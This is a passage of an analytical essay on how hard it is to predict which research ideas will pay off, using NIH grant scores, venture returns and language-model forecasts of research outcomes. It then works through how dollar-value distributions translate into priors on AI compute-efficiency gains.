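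*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It included only the 102,740 projects with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. Of the 1,987 projects with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

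The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both find a real but weak relationship. Projects in Li and Agha's data had a mean of 291 citations and a median of 116, which implies that the standard deviation of log citations is about 1.4. A 15% difference is about an eighth of that, so the correlation would be about 0.12 and R² between 1% and 2%.

They differ more on how far down the ranking reviewers can still tell projects apart. Fang and colleagues found that projects with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than all those with worse scores, but this was not true from 3 onwards. This is a demanding test because projects with neighbouring scores should differ only slightly, though small differences can add up. Their fitted line falls by 9.6 citations per percentile point, or 96 over ten points. Some of that slope may be an artefact, since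 newer projects faced stricter funding limits and benefited from a general rise in citations.

Two earlier studies of funded projects, each at a single NIH institute, found no correlation. One covered just over 400 projects, too few to detect a correlation of 0.09 reliably. The other covered 1,492, which would usually be enough, so its result is harder to dismiss.

All these studies leave out rejected proposals. If reviewers are good at spotting hopeless projects, their scores should predict outcomes better across all applications than among the funded ones. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can recognise serious flaws, and suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery.

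### Venture investors

Venture capitalists have a strong financial incentive to recognise exceptional ideas early. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined US start-ups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns.

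The economists also obtained the records of one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners scored each start-up when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual return was only 0.1, and the biggest successes had about the same distribution of scores as the failures. Among a group of individual "angel" investors, the correlation was below 0.1.

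As with the NIH projects, these figures cover only the ideas that investors chose to fund. Jang also examined a venture firm's scores for start-ups it rejected. The start-ups it funded did better than those it scored and rejected, which did better than those it never scored. The firm therefore had some ability to pick better start-ups, although its money and advice may also have helped the ones it funded.

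The firm's rating of the founding team best predicted whether a start-up would raise at least $1 million, but it did not explain larger funding rounds. Ratings of the market and the product predicted those better. A rating that helps separate good ideas from bad ones may therefore not help much in predicting which good ideas will be hugely successful.

Investors deal with this uncertainty by paying for information in stages. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of returning $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose an early test succeeds one time in ten, and success raises the chance of the $10,000 return to 10%. Continuing after a successful test is then worth $890 on average, so the test is worth buying at any price below $89.

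AI laboratories similarly test an algorithm in a small model first, although the results may not predict its performance at large scale. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to an idea that has passed several such tests than to one that only sounds promising.

### The timing of important work

A researcher's career stage does not predict when their best work will come. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper falls at random in the sequence of their papers. If someone publishes 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the most cited, whether it comes first or last. The finding is only about the order of a scientist's papers, so some scientists may still be far more likely than others to write an important one.

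Even after publication, recognition can take decades. Papers that people ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite are called "sleeping beauties". One example is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which physicists cited mostly after 1980.

### Predicting citations by machine

Software can learn from far more papers than any reviewer could read. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper using the titles, abstracts and publication dates.

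They showed each model every pair in both orders and required the right answer both times, so that it couldn't score well by favouring whichever paper was listed first. Random guessing would score 25%. Their best model scored 82.7% on the main test and 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without special training.

This is much better than one might expect from the weak relationships in the NIH data, but the task is easier. The paired papers differ clearly in citations, whereas NIH reviewers compare proposals that are all fairly good. The models also see finished abstracts, which often reveal whether an idea worked. Predicting citations partly means predicting which topics will be popular. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss papers whose influence comes late.

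Predicting which of two papers will be cited more does not show how large the difference will be. A model gets the same credit for a correct choice whether that paper receives twice as many citations as the other or a thousand times as many. Systems trained on patent renewals have the same problem.

### Language models as judges of research ideas

Experimental results measure a machine-learning idea more directly than citations do. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether language models could predict which would win on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than guessing.

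On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five human experts was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time, a difference of only seven pairs. Published methods are also a biased sample, because authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old one. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent about 103 hours each implementing. The system was right in 21 of them, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

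Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether large differences are easier to predict. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, they used results from public leaderboards and grouped pairs by the gap between the two scores. They measured the gap in standard deviations of all scores on the same leaderboard. As in the citation test, a model had to be right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%:

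| Pairs | Small fine-tuned model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of about 1 standard deviation | 71% | 62% |
| Gap of about 2 | 86% | 61% |
| Gap of about 3 | 85% | 56% |
| Fields other than language processing | 46% | 46% |

The fine-tuned model did better when the gap was larger, though not beyond two standard deviations. GPT-5 did no better with larger gaps. The fine-tuned model also lost its advantage outside the field it was trained on, so much of what it learned may be specific to language processing.

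Asking for a number instead of a choice directly tests whether a forecaster can foresee how large an idea's effect will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight machine-learning tasks. The same or other models then predicted the score each change would produce. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, with an R² of 0.49, and it correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82% of the ideas. Kimi K3 was the least accurate, with an R² of 0.13.

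Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show this pattern, because expectations vary less than outcomes. Checking calibration requires grouping ideas by their predicted change and averaging the actual changes. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its forecasts were slightly too extreme.

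The R² of 0.49 probably overstates how well the model would choose between serious proposals. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, to get a wide range of outcomes. A laboratory chooses among ideas that are all meant to help, which are harder to tell apart. The R² also varied by task, from 0.94 for classifying toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

Evidence on whether such judgments improve real choices is mixed. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on recent language-processing papers, and a separate system attempted them all. Choosing a model's top-ranked experiment identified the most valuable one, as judged by other models, more often than choosing at random. But it was not clearly better than choosing the experiment the model had written down first.

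*TasteVal* gives a more favourable result for models that can learn from each experiment before choosing the next. Across seven research tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If this advantage were equivalent to trying 2.3 times as many ideas in Kortum's model with α = 5, the best idea would be about 18% better.

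This advantage in computation has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

### Ranking ideas and foreseeing extreme values

A weak prediction can still be very useful when values are heavy-tailed. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas whose values are lognormal with σ = 2, and it can afford to develop 100 of them. Reviewers score every idea, and the scores have a correlation of ρ with log value. If scores and log values together follow a bell-shaped distribution, the 100 ideas with the highest scores hold on average a share of the total value equal to

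Φ(ρσ − 1.28)

This is the earlier formula for the top tenth's share, with σ multiplied by the correlation:

| Correlation, ρ | Chance of picking the better of two ideas | Share of value in the chosen 100 | Chance that they include the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 25% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 39% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 55% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.1, like that of the venture firm's scores, reviewers are barely better than chance at comparing two ideas, but the portfolio they choose is worth 40% more than a random one. With a correlation of 0.3, it is worth two and a half times as much as a random one. If σ were only 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 would add just 29%, because a modest ability to rank ideas is worth less when the tail is lighter.

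Finding the single best idea is much harder. The idea with the highest score is the most valuable of the 1,000 only about 1% of the time when the correlation is 0.3, and about 11% of the time when it is 0.7.

Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea a model ranks highest would have, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is 70%. This assumes that gains follow a bell curve. If they are lognormal instead, the 70% applies to the logarithm of the gain. In the example, the top-ranked idea would then typically be worth about 90 times the median idea, but only a seventh as much as the best one.

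The table also assumes that reviewers can tell a good idea from an enormously valuable one as easily as they can tell a bad idea from a mediocre one. Suppose instead that a judge knows only whether each idea is in the better or worse half. Two random ideas fall in different halves half the time, and the judge has to guess otherwise. The judge therefore picks the better idea 75% of the time, the same as reviewers whose scores have a correlation of 0.7. But 100 ideas chosen at random from the better half would hold only about 20% of the total value, compared with 55% for those reviewers' choices, and would include the best idea 20% of the time instead of 90%.

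Testing whether a model can pick the better of two ideas therefore cannot show whether it can foresee a breakthrough. The NIH data offer some evidence that people can foresee breakthroughs to a small extent, since better scores went with a larger percentage increase in the most-cited papers than in citations overall. But this could also happen if better scores went with slightly better results across the whole range, because a small shift in a distribution has its largest proportional effect in the far tail. The experiments on algorithms so far include too few extreme successes to show whether anyone can recognise one in advance.

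## Turning money values into compute savings

Data on patents and licences include many more extreme successes than experiments on algorithms do, so a forecaster may want to use their value distribution. But those values are in dollars, and the forecast needs the compute-efficiency gain, m. Converting dollars to m requires an assumption about how much a saving in computation is worth, and the tail of the resulting distribution depends heavily on that assumption.

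### Three conversions

Economic historians had a similar problem in valuing railways, which made transport much cheaper. According to Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, the best-founded measure is consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers when a price falls. Buyers save on the amount they were already buying and gain a little on each extra unit they buy because of the lower price.

Suppose a company spends B on training, and a new algorithm cuts the cost of any given training result by a factor of m. How much more training the company then does depends on its elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 0, it does the same amount as before. If ε is 1, halving the price doubles the amount, so the bill stays the same. For a constant ε, rearranging Leunig's formula for consumer surplus gives

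value = B × (m^(ε − 1) − 1) / (ε − 1)

This one formula contains three different conversions:

- **Fixed work (ε = 0).** The value is B(1 − 1/m), the amount saved on the old bill.
- **Logarithmic (ε = 1).** As ε approaches 1, the formula approaches B × ln m.
- **Power (ε above 1).** For large gains, the value grows as m^β, where β = ε − 1.

They are only illustrations, because the right ε for training the largest AI models is unknown. The table gives the value of an algorithm as a multiple of B:

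| Gain, m | Fixed work | Logarithmic | Power, β = 0.5 | Power, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 18 | 99 |

The conversions nearly agree about a 15% gain, but they differ a hundredfold about a gain of 100.

Historians often use a simpler measure, the social saving, which is the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it does now without the invention. If ε is 1 and m is 10, the company now does ten times as much training for the same bill, B. Without the algorithm this training would cost 10B, so the social saving is 9B, nearly four times the consumer surplus. Leunig shows that the two measures almost agree for small price cuts and diverge as the cuts get larger. For British passenger railways in 1865, where the price fell to an eighth and the elasticity was 1.3,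 the social saving is 4.5 times the surplus. The biggest inventions therefore look even bigger relative to the rest when measured by social saving instead of consumer surplus.

### From a dollar tail to a tail in m

Under the fixed-work conversion, no algorithm can be worth more than the bill B it applies to. If every algorithm applied to the same bill, their values could not have a Pareto tail, however unequal the technical gains were. Suppose m follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1, so its mean is infinite. Value is then uniformly distributed between 0 and B, and the top tenth of algorithms account for only 19% of the total. A heavy tail in dollar values would have to come from differences in B.

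Under the logarithmic conversion, a Pareto tail in value gives ln m a Pareto tail with the same index. If c is the smallest value of ln m, the chance that m exceeds x is

(c / ln x)^α

Because ln x grows slowly, this probability falls more slowly than any negative power of x, so the gain m has an infinite mean however high α is. Lognormal values also give m an infinite mean, even though all their moments are finite. Under this conversion, we can't infer whether m has a finite mean from whether dollar values do.

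Under the power conversion, m exceeds a high level x when value exceeds a threshold proportional to x^β, so the tail index of m is αβ. With α = 0.7, the index is 0.35 if β is 0.5, 0.7 if β is 1, and 1.4 if β is 2. m has a finite mean only in the last case.

The conversions can imply very different gains for the same value. Suppose that values are Pareto with α = 0.7, and the median algorithm has a gain of 1.15 and is worth 0.14B. About 2% of algorithms are then worth more than 100 times the median, or 14B. Under the fixed-work conversion, no algorithm can be worth that much. A value of 14B implies a gain of 15 under the power conversion with β = 1, and a gain of e^14, or about 1.2 million, under the logarithmic conversion. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to one change is 352, at 2023 scale. If the logarithmic conversion is roughly right, most of the tail of dollar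 values must come from something other than m.

### Evidence for the logarithmic conversion

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Each tenfold increase in a model's training computation raised the translators' earnings by $0.19 a minute, or 16.1%. The conversion is logarithmic because the fitted line adds the same amount for every tenfold step. If a better algorithm has the same effect as more computation, a tenfold gain is worth $0.19 a minute to each translator and a 15% gain is worth about one cent a minute.

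A tenfold increase in the model's computation helped slower translators more, cutting their time by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for faster translators. Larger models tend to be newer, so some of the apparent effect of computation may come from better algorithms.

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to separate the effects of computation and algorithmic progress in an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. A tenfold increase in computation cut their working time by 6.3%, about half the effect for translators, and had no statistically significant effect on earnings. Algorithmic progress accounted for 44% of the improvement over time. The quality of the models' own work rose steadily with computation, but the quality of the work people did with them did not. The value of a better algorithm may therefore rise faster once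 people no longer limit the quality of the work.

Both experiments measure value to people already using AI for a set task. Better models also attract new users and make new tasks possible, so total value could grow faster than logarithmically. The logarithmic conversion is a reasonable starting point for existing uses, but these experiments can't rule out a power conversion for the whole market.

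### The heaviest factor sets the tail

An invention's private value is roughly its technical gain multiplied by the size of its market and the share of the benefit that the owner keeps. If one of these factors has a much heavier tail than the others, it determines the tail of the private value.

The exact result is Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states clearly. Take two independent positive quantities, R and Z. If R has tail index α, and Z has a finite moment of some order above α, then R × Z also has tail index α. For very large x,

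P(R × Z > x) ≈ (average of Z^α) × P(R > x)

*A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) notes that Breiman first stated the theorem for an index α between 0 and 1. That range includes the 0.7 that Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for financial returns.

Suppose market size has a Pareto tail with an index of 0.7, and the technical gain, ln m, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. The average of (ln m)^0.7 is then 0.29. If every invention had ln m = 0.2, the average would be 0.32. Variation in technical gain therefore makes very large values only about 9% less common, and the tail index is 0.7 either way.

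The most valuable inventions would also be technically unremarkable, and their high value would come from their markets. Among inventions above a very high value, ln m would average 0.34 instead of 0.2, a gain of about 1.4 instead of 1.2.

A tail index of 0.7 in dollar values could come from markets or from technical gains, and a researcher who sees only the dollar values cannot tell which. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) discusses the reverse of the lemma. If a product has tail index α and one factor has a light enough tail, then under suitable conditions the other factor must have index α. Multiplying by an independent factor cannot make a heavy tail lighter, so if value is proportional to ln m, the tail index of ln m must be at least 0.7.

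The owner's share can't produce a Pareto tail, because it never exceeds 100%. It can still make values more unequal overall, for example if some owners keep nearly all the benefit and others lose it to imitators.

If an invention's value is its technical gain multiplied by its market size, and the two are independent and lognormal, the variances of their logarithms add. With a log spread of 2 for value and 1.5 for market size, the technical gain has a log spread of √(4 − 2.25), or about 1.3. A spread of 1.5 for market size is plausible because the stock-market estimates have a similar spread, most of which comes from differences between companies, though that method may exaggerate those differences.

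These calculations assume that technical gains are independent of market size, which may be wrong. Large markets attract more researchers, who may find bigger improvements or may already have found the best ones. If the technical gain is proportional to market size to the power 0.2, a tail index of 0.7 for market size implies an index of 0.7/1.2, or 0.58, for value. If the power is −0.2, the index for value is 0.7/0.8, or 0.88.

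### One market for frontier training

Patents cover everything from toilets to cancer drugs, so their markets differ enormously in size. Algorithms for training the largest AI models are all meant to reduce the same few companies' bills. Within one company and year, B is nearly the same for every algorithm, so a forecaster who applies the dollar tail to m includes differences in market size that barely exist among these algorithms.

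B does change over time. If training bills doubled every year, an algorithm with a gain of 1.15 would be worth 32 times as much to a company that adopted it five years later. Dollar values recorded over those years would be very unequal even if every algorithm had the same gain.

Some algorithms also affect only part of the computation. If a step uses 20% of the computation and a method makes it ten times as efficient, the total falls to 82% of its original level, a 1.22-fold gain. Eliminating the step would give only a 1.25-fold gain. An algorithm must affect at least 90% of the computation to achieve a tenfold gain. This makes very large gains unlikely from improvements to single components, but not from methods that let a model learn as much from fewer examples, because those reduce all of the computation.

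### Important discoveries with tiny speed-ups

The most important discoveries don't always have the largest gains. There is a clear example among the 372 AI-generated mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picks out new algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Both break a barrier that had stood since the 1960s by taking fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input.

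Mathematicians had widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication, according to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. The new algorithm takes about n × (log n)^(1 − δ) steps, where δ is 2^(−182) in OpenAI's first write-up. Ignoring constant factors, its gain over the old method is therefore

m = (log n)^δ

For a number with 10^80 binary digits, roughly one per atom in the observable universe, m exceeds 1 by about one part in 10^54. m would reach 2 only if the number had 2^(2^(2^182)) binary digits.

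Harvey, who helped develop the previous best method, nevertheless calls this an enormous improvement. All the progress between 1971 and the n log n method had removed only a factor of log log n. For large enough numbers, (log n)^δ exceeds any power of log log n, however small δ is. Harvey is judging the running time as numbers grow without limit, but a company cares about the numbers it actually multiplies.

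Constant factors also matter. In *What AI math is like* (on the blog vitalik.eth, 2026), the programmer Vitalik Buterin describes most of the recent AI-found algorithms as "galactic", meaning their constants are too large for the algorithms to be useful at any practical size. The usual fast way to multiply splits each number into digits, applies a Fourier transform, multiplies the results position by position and transforms back. The new multiplication method arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions and does the transforms along all of them at once. This turns much of the work into huge batches of a simpler operation, the Walsh transform, which the algorithm can do slightly faster when there are enough of them. At ordinary sizes, organising the batches would take far more work than it saves.

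OpenAI's next result on the Fourier transform, in November, was a much larger improvement. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the new algorithm needs only about n × √(log n) operations in a standard theoretical model. Ignoring constants, this reduces the number of operations by a factor of √(log n), or only about 4.5 for a signal of a million samples. Maier expects very little to change in practice, because the model ignores data movement, which takes up most of the real running time.

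Matrix multiplication matters more for AI, since it makes up most of the work of training a neural network. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes another OpenAI result from November, that the best possible method takes about n^(9/4) steps for an n-by-n matrix. The ordinary method takes about n³, and the ratio between the two is 1,000 when n = 10,000, but constant factors could easily cancel this too.

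Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results but expects that people who understood the ideas behind them would find some. A discovery's importance may therefore lie in what it makes possible later, which m does not measure. Conversely, switching to a faster software library produced one of the largest gains in the NanoGPT speedrun without any new mathematics. Citation counts and other evidence that discoveries are very unequal in importance are therefore weak evidence about the distribution of m.

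### Three priors with the same median

The choice of distribution matters even if forecasters agree about the typical improvement. All three of these priors have a median gain of about 15%:

- **Exponential.** ln m has a mean of 0.2. This makes m itself Pareto with an index of 5, as in the earlier example of Kortum's model.
- **Lognormal.** ln m has a median of 0.14 and a log spread of 1.5, similar to the renewal estimates for British and German patents.
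- **Pareto.** ln m has a minimum of 0.05 and an index of 0.7, as if the estimate for financial returns applied directly to the logarithm of technical gains.

This is how likely each makes a gain of at least a given size:

| Gain, m | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| 2 | 3% | 14% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | practically nil | 1% | 4% |
| 1 million | practically nil | 0.1% | 2% |

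A tenfold gain is about 3,000 times as likely under the lognormal prior as under the exponential one. The lognormal and Pareto priors are almost the same up to a twofold gain and differ by a factor of about two at a tenfold gain.

The Pareto prior is hard to believe for very large gains. It implies that one improvement in 50 would let a company repeat a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 10²⁰. This happens because the prior applies the tail of the dollar-value distribution to ln m without first removing differences in market size. The exponential prior may give large gains too little probability, since it makes even a tenfold gain almost impossible.

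### What a few dozen measurements can tell us

Suppose researchers have measured 30 independent improvements and count how many have a gain of at least 10. Each prior gives a different probability for the result:

| Tenfold gains among 30 | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 39% | 12% |
| One | 0.03% | 37% | 26% |
| Two | practically nil | 17% | 28% |

If a forecaster initially considers the three priors equally likely, finding no tenfold gain raises the probability of the exponential to 66% and lowers the lognormal to 26% and the Pareto to 8%. Finding just one lowers the exponential to about 0.05%, with the lognormal at 59% and the Pareto at 41%, so the sample hardly distinguishes between the last two.

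It would take about 140 improvements to tell the lognormal and the Pareto apart. With that many, the lognormal would predict about four tenfold gains and the Pareto about ten, a difference of roughly two standard errors. A single gain below the Pareto's minimum of about 5% would rule it out with less data, but that minimum is an arbitrary part of the example, and researchers often can't detect or don't publish such small gains.

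These figures depend on agreement about whether a tenfold gain has occurred, but the measured gain can vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a loss of 5.3, but 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. At the amount of compute typical of 2017, they estimated the gap at about 77 times. If the other 29 improvements were all small, choosing the lower loss would change the count of tenfold gains from zero to one, and the probability of the exponential prior from 66% to 0.05%. A forecaster therefore needs to choose the scale before counting, preferably that of the training runs in the forecast.

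Published innovations are also a selected group, so a single large gain among them is weaker evidence for a heavy tail than a single large gain in a complete record of innovations.

### What counts as one innovation

A 77-fold gain can count as one innovation or as six innovations of about 2.06-fold each, because the six gains multiply to about 77. The Transformer comparison has this problem because the modern version includes several later refinements. Splitting a large gain into small ones removes a gain of at least tenfold from the sample, and grouping small improvements can create one.

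The exponential prior shows how much this matters. If the gains of separate improvements multiply fully, the chance of a combined gain of at least 10 rises rapidly with the number in the group:

| Improvements in the group | Chance of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 29% |

Real gains overlap, so actual groups would achieve less. But two forecasters who agree about individual ideas could still give very different answers if one is thinking of single ideas and the other of whole training recipes.

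Grouping has less effect on the shape of a Pareto tail. If ln m is Pareto, the tail index stays the same, and a group of ten exceeds a very high level about ten times as often as a single improvement does, usually because one member is very large.

A similar problem arises as training runs grow over time, because some old algorithms save more compute in larger runs. If a forecaster records each year's increase in savings as a new innovation, one discovery becomes a series of moderate gains. If the forecaster counts the discovery once, the recorded saving depends on the year it was measured.

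The best unit depends on the question. To judge whether one idea could put a laboratory far ahead of its rivals, a forecaster should count separate discoveries, including the refinements a rival would need to copy. For a plan that limits AI companies by their models' pretraining loss, the relevant unit is the total gain from one large training run to the next, because a company can introduce a year's improvements all at once.
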